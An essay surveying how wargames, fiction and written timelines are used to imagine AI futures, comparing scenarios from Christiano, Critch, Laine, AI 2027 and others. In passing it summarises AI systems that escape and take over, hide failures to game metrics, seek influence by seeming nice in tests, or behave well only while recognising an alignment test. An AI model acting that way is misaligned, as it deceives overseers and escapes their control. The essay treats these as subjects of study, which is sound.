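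Changing one assumption can reverse the result. In one version of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and people won easily. In another version, China's government was the competent and worried one, and the AI systems won easily. Someone who played in both games attributes the difference to China having less computing power and fewer allies, which leaves it little to offer an American government that doesn't want a deal. But Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese side could have played more aggressively. Each version was played only once, so nobody can tell whether China's position or the players' choices decided the result.

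### The designers' replies

The people who run these games make many of these criticisms themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the same three people designed Intelligence Rising, ran it and wrote the study, and that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They want other teams to build their own games and compare results, and to try theirs with players from other parts of the world. They also say that the game is mainly for teaching, so it doesn't have to predict the future to be useful.

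Avin and colleagues rely on a discussion at the end of each game to correct the facilitator's biases. The facilitator reveals what was secret, and players say which decisions they found unrealistic. Players can catch a bad ruling about something they understand better than the facilitator, but they won't notice an assumption that everyone in the room shares.

The designers have a better answer to the complaint that the game's technology develops too fast. They set its pace faster than they expected real progress to be, partly to show players that this could happen, and by 2024 that pace had turned out to be surprisingly accurate. This supports their technology tree, but we can learn little from it about how governments would behave.

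*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledges that games can't predict the future but replies that most analysts can't either. A game can still show players what they would have to give up to get what they want.

Researchers who want stronger evidence can run games as experiments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends changing one thing at a time and playing often enough to separate a real effect from chance. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues used a wargame to compare the decisions of 107 national security experts with those of language models. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one RAND AGI scenario about a robot insurgency, in which players simulate a meeting of the president's top security advisers. Repeating a scenario helps show which decisions depend on the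 players, but four runs are too few to estimate how often real officials would make the same choice.

Cost is one reason there aren't more role-playing exercises. CSIS estimates that a typical US government wargame costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The AI Futures Project's exercise is much cheaper to run, but developing its rules and materials took about a month of work, and changing the starting situation takes further work. Sentinel, a group that prepares for global emergencies, has built a program called grim in which language models determine what happens, so a team can play many more games. But if the models underestimate how cautious governments would be, playing more games won't correct the error.

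A role-playing exercise can help a scenario writer by raising a possibility just once. After a lie detector came up in AI 2027's war games, the writers could work out for themselves how it would affect a treaty. If one player finds a way to cheat on an inspection that the writer thought was foolproof, the writer has to fix the inspection or explain why nobody would try. To say how likely the cheating is, the writer needs evidence from outside the game, such as how governments have behaved under earlier treaties.

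## What can fiction show that a dated timeline cannot?

The lie-detector scenario describes the treaty and its daily test for leaders in only a few lines. A chronicle like this covers several governments over several years, leaving little room for anything beyond each side's decisions. A short story could spend its whole length on one morning under the treaty.

Suppose the story follows Ruth, an invented deputy science adviser at the White House. At seven she reads a message from an inspector who thinks an American laboratory has broken the treaty's limit on training runs, though the laboratory's records might just be wrong. The president takes the test at nine. If Ruth passes the message on, the president will have to admit to knowing about a possible violation, and the treaty may collapse over a clerical error. If she waits until ten, the president can truthfully deny knowing about one.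 Nobody has ever told Ruth to hold anything back, but the last colleague who brought her boss bad news at eight now works in another building, and her boss no longer opens messages before nine.

A timeline could cover the same development by stating that officials began to shield their leaders from unwelcome facts, and a reader might picture a conspiracy. In the scene, a conscientious person does it to save a treaty she believes in, following an unwritten rule she learned in her office. The scene also raises practical questions that the chronicle left out, such as who knows when the test takes place and whether anyone asks the president about avoiding information.

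The story leaves out a great deal in exchange. The reader doesn't learn what is happening in Beijing because Ruth doesn't know. An author who describes one day in 2029 can also avoid explaining how the world got there, whereas gaps between the years are easy to spot in a timeline.

### Science fiction prototyping in five steps

Some organisations commission fiction for this purpose. Brian David Johnson became Intel's first futurist in 2010, according to Scientific American's *Intel Futurist Discusses Data's Secret Life, the Ghost of Computing*. He writes short stories and comics, based on real research, about what a technology might do to people, a method he calls science fiction prototyping. In an interview with Farsight, *How Futurists Use Science Fiction to Model Future Threats*, he calls ordinary scenario planning "bloodless" because it rarely captures how messy and cruel people can be.

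Johnson tells beginners that a good story needs a person, a place and a problem, as Society for Science's *Writing the Future* reports. Johnson's book on the method sets out five steps, which would produce Ruth's story like this:

1. Choose the science and build a world around it. The author reads about lie detection and decides that the device can tell whether people believe what they are saying, but not whether it is true.
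2. Find the point where the science changes that world. The treaty takes effect and both leaders sit their first test.
3. Work out the consequences for people. Knowing about a violation becomes dangerous, so staff stop passing on doubtful reports.
4. Find the point where a person has to respond. Ruth must decide before nine o'clock.
5. Ask what the story has taught its readers. A treaty negotiator might conclude that inspectors should take the test too.

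The last step is the main difference from ordinary fiction. A magazine editor might prefer to end on Ruth's decision, but the negotiator needs to know what to change in the treaty.

Johnson's work for the US Army Cyber Institute included *Quantum Winner*, a story about three soldiers in a battle whose encryption fails and whose GPS stops working. The word "quantum" appears only in the title, because Johnson wanted to show what the technology does rather than how it works. For the networking company Cisco, he made *Two Days After Tuesday*, a graphic novella in which attackers begin by sending a fraudulent email to a small firm at the edge of a supply chain. They then create a weak point at a port, smuggle in a radioactive bomb and set it off in Manhattan at rush hour.

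The Cisco story is probably more useful to a security team, since somebody could have stopped the attack at any step. A soldier who reads *Quantum Winner* may understand better what losing GPS would be like, but still won't know how likely it is. Johnson recalls an Intel colleague who left a meeting because it upset him that someone could use his technology to cause harm. That is good evidence that the stories affect people, but it doesn't show whether Intel then designed safer products. Johnson, who also works as a consultant, has an interest in the answer.

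He does have a practical argument for the method, which is that an organisation can't train its staff to be Isaac Asimov but can teach them a procedure and repeat it every year. Similar methods have spread in computing research. Barnett and colleagues found an average of two papers a year using scenarios between 2015 and 2020, and 15 in 2024. One purpose they identified was to help marginalised groups imagine their own technological futures, which matters because the writer of a story chooses whose daily life it describes.

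### Invented objects, endnotes and the French Red Team

Design fiction needs hardly any plot. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling used the term in his 2005 book *Shaping Things*, and the designer Julian Bleecker developed the idea in a 2009 essay, *Design Fiction*. Designers make an ordinary object from a possible future, such as an advertisement or a user manual, and let people work out what kind of world would produce it. For the lie-detector treaty, a designer could make a form that White House staff sign each morning to confirm that they have told the president nothing since midnight. People who have worked in an office would see what had gone wrong. But two people could infer different histories from the same form, so such objects are better for starting a discussion than for testing a chain of causes.

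P. W. Singer and August Cole write thrillers with hundreds of endnotes. In *Ghost Fleet* (2015), China attacks the United States, and hidden flaws in Chinese-made chips cripple American aircraft. Their 2020 novel *Burn-In* follows an FBI agent who works with a robot. They limit themselves to technology that exists or is in development, and the notes let readers check it. A note can establish that someone could hide a flaw in a chip, but the idea that China would start a war depends on Singer and Cole's judgement.

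Gwern Branwen's 2022 AI takeover story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, uses a similar format and links many of its technical details to research papers. Readers have to check the connections between events as well as the linked papers, because a sequence of events can be unlikely even if each one is based on a real finding.

The French defence ministry announced in 2019 that it would recruit science fiction writers to imagine threats its own planners might miss. The writers and artists of this Red Team described conflicts set between 2030 and 2060, with advice from scientists and military staff. In one published scenario, people live inside "safe spheres", personalised digital realities, and the army has to evacuate a city whose residents no longer agree on what is happening around them. Evacuating a city is a familiar military task, but planners assume that everyone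 can see the same danger. The ministry keeps some of the scenarios secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the work changed any plans.

### How stories about AI use these techniques

Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003) begins in a fast-food restaurant in North Carolina, where a computer program called Manna takes over the managers' work. It tells the staff through headsets when to empty a bin and when to clean the toilets. The workers keep their jobs at first because the program can't do physical work. A timeline might record only that restaurants adopted management software, and a reader would probably expect the cleaners to lose their jobs before the managers did. The narrator also describes what it is like to follow a voice's instructions all day. In the second half, he moves to a utopia in Australia where everyone shares the wealth that robots produce. The characters there spend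 much of their time explaining how their society works, so this part reads more like an essay and is less convincing as a picture of daily life.

*AI 2041* (2021) follows each of ten stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan with an essay on the technology by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee. In "The Golden Elephant", a family in Mumbai buys insurance from a company whose AI adjusts the premium to their behaviour. The premium rises when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. The AI has learned patterns from data about a society in which caste affects people's lives, although nobody programmed it to consider caste. The essay can then explain how such a system learns to pursue a narrow goal. A reader who doubts that insurers would have so much data can still understand the mechanism.

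The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), made by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, opens with a product launch at which a cheerful executive demonstrates a tiny drone that recognises a face and kills its target with an explosive charge. Imitation news reports then show unknown attackers using the drones against politicians and students. The audience hears the sales pitch before seeing the victims and may briefly find the pitch persuasive. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected that the film left out the defences governments would build. Russell and his co-authors replied that defences against large numbers of small drones would be hard to provide. The film, which runs about eight minutes, can't settle this dispute and shows viewers only one side of it.

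The Future of Life Institute combined timelines and fiction in its 2022 worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to supply a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for each year, and two short stories about a day in 2045. If a character in a story works four hours a week, a judge can look in the timeline for an explanation of how the character can afford to. The rules required AGI to have existed for at least five years in a world that was going well. The entries were therefore normative scenarios and provide no evidence about the chance of catastrophe.

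Fiction can have branch points too. *The Workflow as Medium* (Ackerman, 2025) describes two graphic novellas about AI governance that Ackerman made with AI tools, each leading to a choice between two futures. In *The Steward*, an AI runs a city for its residents' own good and gradually takes away their freedom. *Fork the Vote* compares a central AI that nobody can inspect with a network of AIs that begin to collude. Ackerman hopes the stories will help the public discuss such systems, but leaves testing them on readers to future work.

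Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a story in the middle of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company, Galvanic, builds an AI called Sable that escapes and eventually destroys humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as a novice can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. They don't offer the plot as a forecast, so their argument doesn't depend on whether a reader finds one of Sable's moves silly or the story gripping. A gripping story may still make the argument feel more convincing.

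### What absorption does to readers' beliefs

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Green and Brock tested whether people who become absorbed in a story adopt beliefs that fit it. They called this absorption "transportation" and measured it with 15 questions about attention, emotion and mental images.

In Green and Brock's first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death. Some were told that it came from a newspaper and others that it was fiction. Among the 97 students in the first experiment, the more absorbed half thought such violence was more common, averaging 11.35 on an index combining two questions, compared with 10.26 for the other half. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference could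 more easily have arisen by chance. The label made no difference to how absorbed the students were, and usually none to their beliefs.

In the second experiment, 69 students read the story and then circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about four passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled more than ten. The third experiment, with 274 students, added a version presented as a doctor's dream, and the label again had little effect.

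These experiments couldn't show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. Many students forgot whether they had read fact or fiction, so the label may have had no effect because they ignored it.

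The fourth experiment dealt with both problems. Its story, "Two Were Left", is about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe, neither of whom will kill the other. Green and Brock asked some readers to look for words that a nine- or ten-year-old wouldn't understand, which made them less absorbed. They also made all readers confirm whether the story was fact or fiction before starting. Students then rated their agreement with statements about loyalty and friendship on a seven-point scale:

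| Group | Average agreement with the story's values |
|---|---|
| Read no story, or an unrelated one | 4.50 |
| Read the story while looking for difficult words | 4.65 |
| Read the story normally | 4.86 |

This is better evidence that absorption itself matters, although the effect is modest. The two groups of readers differed by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference became statistically uncertain when Green and Brock controlled for how well students remembered the facts. Readers who knew they had read fiction changed as much as those who thought it was history.

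Later research mostly supports a small effect. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) combined 132 results and found that people who are more absorbed in a story tend to hold attitudes and intentions closer to the story's. *Meta-Analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and matching beliefs, or about 3 percent of the variation between people. Its results on whether fiction persuades as well as fact were mixed. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a follow-up with 152 students, found that absorbed readers also considered the story more realistic.

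None of these experiments used stories about AI, and labeling a scenario "fiction" is different from saying it has a 5 percent chance. Still, an author who makes a scenario more gripping should expect readers to notice fewer of its mistakes. Calling it "only a story" probably won't prevent this. It would be safer to ask readers to go back through the text and mark the steps they doubt, as in the second experiment.

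### Does fiction count as evidence?

Long before he wrote about Sable, Yudkowsky complained that people kept answering his arguments about AI with films. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that nobody should draw conclusions about the world from events an author made up. People who mention *The Terminator* don't believe it happened, but they ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as they would about a historical case.

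Yudkowsky admits to doing this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's injuries.

One of his reasons is that storytellers select for drama. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, because it wouldn't be fun to watch, even if it is more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots. Another reason is that a story has to pick one possibility, even if its author has no interest in drama. A forecaster can give three weapons different probabilities, but a novelist has to choose which one the hero carries. AI 2027 has the same limitation.

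His most interesting argument is that we need evidence even to choose which future to ask about. CFG's nine yes/no variables describe 512 possible futures, and each reliable answer halves the number left. Eight answers leave two futures and a ninth decides between them, so most of the evidence goes into finding the last two candidates. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that work and picked one candidate out of a vast number because a film made it memorable. Even a sceptic who answers "no" has spent the conversation on robot armies instead of, say, how many different kinds of mind an AI could have.

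*Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, a 2010 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a story can give readers ideas they hadn't considered, but that its invented events aren't evidence that something will happen. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* makes the related point that forecasting is good at testing hypotheses but poor at producing them, and gives AI 2027 as an example of a story that can help people find new questions.

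Yudkowsky's argument partly supports this reply. If finding a candidate is most of the work, a source of good candidates is valuable. But fiction is a biased source, with many robot wars and few dull failures that take thirty years and have no villain. He also worries that borrowed stories stop people from imagining anything for themselves. Foresight teams can reduce the bias by choosing the future first, for example from CFG's list of combinations, and then writing a story about a day in it.

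Fiction can suggest hypotheses, but a satisfying ending is no reason to think an outcome more likely until somebody shows that such endings help predict real events. *Forecasting Through Fiction* discusses whether the ending that readers find most fitting might also be more likely than it seems. A commenter proposed testing this by having people read disguised accounts of real events, such as the founding of the United States or the rise of Hitler, and guess what comes next. The respondent welcomed the test but predicted that fiction would do worse than other methods in most areas.

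Ruth's morning is useful even if nobody can show that it would happen. If a diplomat says that a daily lie-detector test would guarantee that leaders comply with the treaty, the story is a counterexample. To estimate how often this would happen, the diplomat would need real cases, such as what officials stop writing down when they know courts or journalists can demand their records.

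## Which other AI futures have been written, and where do they disagree?

In AI 2027, humanity's fate depends on one committee vote in October 2027. Most other written AI futures have no such moment. In some, people lose control over many years without anyone deciding that they should. In others, AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did. A few futures end very well. The authors mostly disagree about whether AI can take over AI research, how fast companies and governments adopt it, whether anyone solves alignment, and whether power ends up in a few hands.

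### Losing control without a takeover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano told a two-part story of AI catastrophe. He thought the usual picture, in which a powerful, malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works much less well for helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. AI widens the gap between these two kinds of goal. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints could start by preventing crime, but eventually the AI hides failures and discourages complaints because that works better. People correct the measures for a while, until the systems become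 too complicated for anyone to see what needs correcting. Most people get richer in the meantime, so experts can honestly disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

In the second part, some AI systems seek influence. They do well in training because good behaviour helps them gain influence, and tests for good behaviour reward the systems that are best at seeming nice. They remain useful until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes several automated systems fail at once. The failures spread, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. The decisive point comes earlier, when society becomes too dependent on automation to recover from such a failure. Christiano doesn't expect people to agree on when that happened.

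Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, wrote several versions of one story, the "Production Web", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the first version, AI replaces managers before engineers, and in the second the order is reversed. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. Every version ends with automated companies that trade mainly with each other and are too well defended to shut down. They gradually use up something people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen. A fast version starts with the release of bargaining software and reaches the same end soon after its first year.

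Competition drives all of these stories, because a company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if one person wanders off or someone else takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change very little, so he also recommends reducing the competitive pressure.

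AIs that served shareholders faithfully could still destroy the air and water that shareholders need, because each company would gain from its own production and suffer only a small part of the damage, as with ordinary pollution. Governments can usually regulate pollution, but in Critch's story they can't, partly because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are receiving cheap goods.

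In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of story into a general argument. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the US economy, and about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI does the work, most people lose their main source of income and their ability to strike. A government funded by taxes from AI companies also has less reason to listen to voters.

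People could lose power while getting richer. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while consumer spending doubles. Consumers' share of total spending falls from 70 percent to 14 percent, and the rest goes to AI-run companies' own projects, such as more data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Neither case has a single branch point. Companies use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes each step harder to reverse.

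*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI even as people lose their jobs. Customers without wages would buy less, which might leave AI companies short of money, and angry voters might elect a government that closes data centres. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, because their AI-run companies can increasingly buy from each other, but voters could act before that happens.

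### Laine's history of 2025 to 2040

Rudolf Laine's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025) is much closer to AI 2027 in form, but Laine names real companies, and several of them stay competitive.

In his 2026, the world writes more code in a week than it did in all of 2020. Companies almost stop hiring programmers but fire few, because managers don't want smaller teams. Office workers work fewer hours and spend more of them supervising software. AI agents that can work more independently arrive in 2027, but simpler automation already does much of the work they could have taken. Late that year, Anthropic shows the American president a model it believes is AGI. The officials don't understand why this one is such a big deal, because for two years AI has been smarter than most people can judge.

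In Laine's story, Anthropic's AI starts improving AI in 2028, but more slowly than some people feared. People still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments in the early 2030s. By then researchers have learned how to make AI systems accept correction, so nobody has to fight a rogue superintelligence. Governments instead face what Laine calls the "intelligence curse", in which a state no longer needs a large population once AI produces most of the wealth. The Chinese Communist Party settles this after a power struggle by promising that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese people.

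The story ends uneasily, with thousands of people giving instructions to thousands of obedient AI systems. Some instructions bring more power than others, so over time whatever spreads fastest comes to dominate. Two early developments decide this outcome. Alignment turns out to be solvable, and AI remains weak at long-term planning. If AI had learned to plan sooner, the story would probably have looked more like AI 2027.

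### Futures that go well

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, and expects them to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He doesn't expect instant progress, because growing cells and running clinical trials still take time. Amodei also wants a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. The main branch point is therefore whether the coalition gets ahead, and he says much less about what happens if China gets ahead first.

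Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is more specific about the next few years in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expected AI to start finding new insights in 2026, and thought robots might do useful work in the real world in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become extremely cheap in the 2030s. He also expects people to adapt to each change, so that it feels less dramatic than it would have sounded beforehand. Altman suggests solving alignment first and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He doesn't explain what companies should do if superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment, which is the situation AI 2027 describes.

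The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on new technologies, published two more detailed futures in 2025 under the name AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts. According to the institute's announcement, each is meant to be plausible under specific conditions, and neither is an official recommendation.

In the first, developers build very capable AI but limit how far it can act on its own. A scientist might use it to design a hundred drugs but would personally decide which ones to test. The decisive choice is to go without autonomous AGI, at least for now. Nearly all the experts interviewed preferred this future in the near term. A reader objected that only one of 39 people in his survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. Someone from the project replied that most of the experts saw this future as temporary,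 leaving time to prepare for AGI. The harder problem is that if one company sells agents while its competitors hold back, customers may prefer the agents.

The second future is called d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In it, many communities and companies develop technologies that help people protect themselves. For example, a neighbourhood's solar panels and batteries earn money by supporting the electricity grid and keep the lights on when it fails. The same reader pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days' power. Petrini and Erkers include one way this future could go wrong, in which poor communities remain vulnerable because they can't afford the good backup systems that rich ones have.

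### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a future in which people stay in control and change is gradual. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that an invention affects society only after several slower steps. Narayanan's slides use AI that writes code as an example. Researchers first develop language models. A company then turns one into a code editor, and some people use it to build simple apps. Much later, people might change their habits and expect software made just for them. A better model speeds up the first step but not necessarily the last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, and they think the future branches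 on whether governments let it continue or treat AI as an emergency.

According to a course page at Aalborg University, the Danish government can mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe slow change, but they expect competition to push people out of decisions. If two insurance companies used the same AI, and one had an employee approve every claim while the other let the AI decide, they would expect the second company to win because it is cheaper and faster. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect errors, lawsuits and regulators to hold it back. Both could be right about different industries, because a mistake in an advertisement does little harm, while a similar mistake in a hospital may force it to close a ward.

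*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain why people share it, but it doesn't affect how fast hospitals adopt AI.

### The futures side by side

| Future | Published | Period and dates | Main driver | Speed | Who decides | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2019 | No dates | AI pursues what is easy to measure | Mostly slow, then perhaps a sudden collapse | Institutions, then automated systems | People lose control |
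| Critch | 2021 | No calendar dates; one version counts days | Competition between companies | Years, or months in the fast version | No single actor | Extinction |
| Amodei | 2024 | The 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | AI does scientific research | Fast, with physical limits | A coalition of democracies | Better health and more wealth |
| Kulveit and colleagues | 2025 | No dates | Companies and states replace people | Gradual | No single actor | Permanent loss of power, perhaps extinction |
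| Laine | 2025 | 2025–2040, with dates | AI spreads through the economy | Fast for software, slower elsewhere | Companies, then the US and China | People survive but steer less and less |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | From 2025, monthly in 2027 | AI research automates itself | Months | One company and the US government | Extinction, or rule by a committee |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | 2025 | Decades, without dated events | People adopt AI products | Decades | Existing institutions | People stay in control |
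| Altman | 2025 | A prediction per year to 2027, then the 2030s | Cheap intelligence and energy | Fast, but feels gradual | AI companies and the public | Abundance |
| Foresight: Tool AI | 2025 | Timeline with milestones | A choice to limit autonomy | Stops short of AGI | Developers and governments | Many of AGI's benefits without AGI |
| Foresight: d/acc | 2025 | Timeline with milestones | Defensive technology | Fast for defence | Many communities and companies | A more resilient but unequal society |

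The scenarios with the most dated events aren't always the fastest. Laine's has more than Altman's or Amodei's, but it covers 15 years. Speed is also relative. Scott Alexander described Laine's scenario as an "extremely slow takeoff" (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it), according to the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, although AI in it solves a famous mathematics problem by 2026.

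### Can AI research speed itself up?

Laine and Kokotajlo both have AI doing AI research by about 2028. In Laine's story, progress stays manageable because the AI has to run experiments that need a lot of computing power, and because it isn't much better than people at "research taste", or knowing which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo accepted in a comment that experiments would slow progress, but he still calculated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the point Laine's story had reached.

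An example shows why taste matters so much. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 50 thinking and writing code and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding 100 times faster, that work takes half a day, but the project still takes 50.5 days, so research goes only about twice as fast. If the AI also chooses experiments so well that it needs just one in ten, the waiting falls to 5 days and the project takes 5.5, about 18 times as fast as without AI.

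Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has to explain how AI would acquire good taste or manage without it. Conversely, Kokotajlo asked why AI companies in Laine's early 2030s would have failed for years to teach their systems to plan and judge over the long term, when people learn to do so. In Laine's story, AI improves at this through longer training, but Laine gives no strong reason why the improvement takes so long.

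The scenarios also disagree about what superintelligence could do in the physical world. In Laine's scenario, factories on Mars are growing fast enough by 2040 to cover the planet by 2055. A reader calculated that one square mile of factories would have to double about 26 times to cover Mars's surface of about 55 million square miles. That would take 26 years at one doubling a year, a rate the reader thought a robotic factory could reach with technology slightly better than today's. But some plants and algae double in a week or less, and machines that did the same would need only six months.

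Responding to a similar complaint, Laine said that AI in his story does keep getting smarter after 2028, but people stop noticing because a lack of intelligence is holding back hardly anything. Amodei also argues that cells and clinical trials limit how much intelligence can speed things up, but he expects much faster progress overall, including a roughly tenfold speedup in biology. So even people who agree that AI will outthink scientists can differ greatly over how much the world will change in a year.

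Slow adoption by businesses doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its best AI on its own research, so it could have an intelligence explosion before hospitals have adopted even the previous year's model. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need an argument about research itself, such as the one about experiments. Christiano made this connection in 2019, when he wrote that AI would be less widely deployed if progress were very fast, and that the same problems would then arise inside a laboratory instead of across society.

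### Alignment and who holds power

Commenters questioned Laine's account of alignment, in which researchers test whether an AI system will let people change its goals, then find training methods that make it more willing. Kokotajlo considered this somewhat plausible and very important if true, but worried that a clever model would recognise the test and behave well only while it lasted. Another commenter thought Laine had simply asserted that the problem was solved. AI 2027's race ending assumes that alignment isn't solved, so a reader who is unsure whether it will be can't dismiss either story.

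Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system obey its owner isn't enough. A company with a perfectly obedient AI could still use it to replace its workers, because otherwise it would lose to a competitor. Laine makes the same point in his ending. One of his readers asked why people would need to understand the world if their AI systems were completely helpful. An honest and brilliant adviser can help people make good decisions about things they don't understand, but only if they can act on the advice, and in Kulveit and colleagues' future most people have no money or votes that matter.

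Writers also disagree about whether one leader is better than many. *AI 2027* gives one company a clear lead, while Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the January 2026 variant from AI Futures Project, has close rivals and several powerful AI systems. In October 2025, Alex Kastner wrote for the same group about the opposite danger, in which a chief executive uses his company's AI to take over quietly.

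A commenter on Laine's scenario expected AI companies with robot armies to replace the American government. Laine doubted it, arguing that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power and that one government faces several companies that compete with each other. He relies even more on how leaders see themselves. American leaders in his story want to be people who love freedom, and Chinese leaders want to preserve their civilisation, so neither group abandons its citizens once they stop being useful.

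He took this idea from Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, a history of the British campaign against slavery. On Laine's reading, many Britons turned against slavery because it offended their image of themselves as a uniquely liberal people. That is a precedent for a powerful group protecting a powerless one. But Britons had traded slaves for well over a century before Parliament banned the trade, and many already thought of their country as free, so a group's self-image may lead it to protect others only after many have been harmed.

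Having many competitors makes a dictatorship less likely, which is the attraction of the d/acc future, but it also creates the competitive pressure that drives Critch's stories. A single leader could slow down, but everyone would have to trust that leader. None of these futures avoids both dangers without some institution working better than it does now.

These futures also leave out much of the world. In Laine's story, Singapore and Estonia test AI doctors, South Korea bans personalised AI companions, and India struggles to build data centres, but the United States and China make the important decisions. The same two countries are in charge in AI 2027, and Amodei's coalition of democracies would be unlikely to work without the United States.

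### What the AI 2027 authors and their critics agree on

Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in a July 2025 post, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. That November, members of both camps published a joint article in Asterisk Magazine, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agreed on more than the titles of those two works suggest.

Both sides expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They agree that it will behave like a normal technology until someone develops what they call strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal at all. Neither side is certain that strong AGI will arrive this decade. They also agree that alignment remains unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion because it would be bad.

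Much of the dispute is therefore about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. The two sides could agree about why a hospital was slow to adopt AI in 2027 and still disagree about what an AI company might be doing in its own data centre. They also agree on alignment, which separates them both from Laine, in whose scenario researchers have largely solved it by 2027.

### Why optimists and sceptics write so few dates

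Kokotajlo asked people who expect a good outcome to write detailed scenarios, but few have. He told jasmi.news that many who understand AI best are busy building it or trying to make it safe. He also thinks some people avoid writing down their expectations so that nobody can criticise them for being wrong.

There are exceptions. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025) offered an alternative timeline with dates within days of AI 2027, and Kokotajlo joined the discussion below it. Foresight turned milestones from its two futures into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, the LessWrong user romeo (2025) described the future they considered most likely, partly to encourage others to do the same. They had worked on the story for only three Sundays and had already changed their mind about some details.

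So lack of time can't be the whole explanation. A hopeful story also has to show how people solve alignment, avoid a war and share the wealth, while a story of catastrophe needs only one of these efforts to fail. An optimist who doesn't know how alignment will be solved can leave that out of an essay, but would have to give a date for the solution in a timeline.

Sceptics have better reasons not to write scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor set out to describe a worldview instead of defending a single prediction. They deny that AI will cross any threshold of ability that suddenly changes society, so they have no obvious event to build a plot around. They also want governments to become resilient to many kinds of trouble, which doesn't require knowing which kind will come first.

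*AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), objects to the whole genre of "speculative non-fiction about AGI", complaining that it treats AGI as a magic substance that dissolves human institutions. Critics quoted on jasmi.news say that AI 2027 hides how much influence people still have and makes disaster look inevitable. Farrell and Shalizi's complaint fits writers who skip from a clever machine to a transformed world, but it fits Laine less well, since his managers, lawyers and regulators delay change for years.

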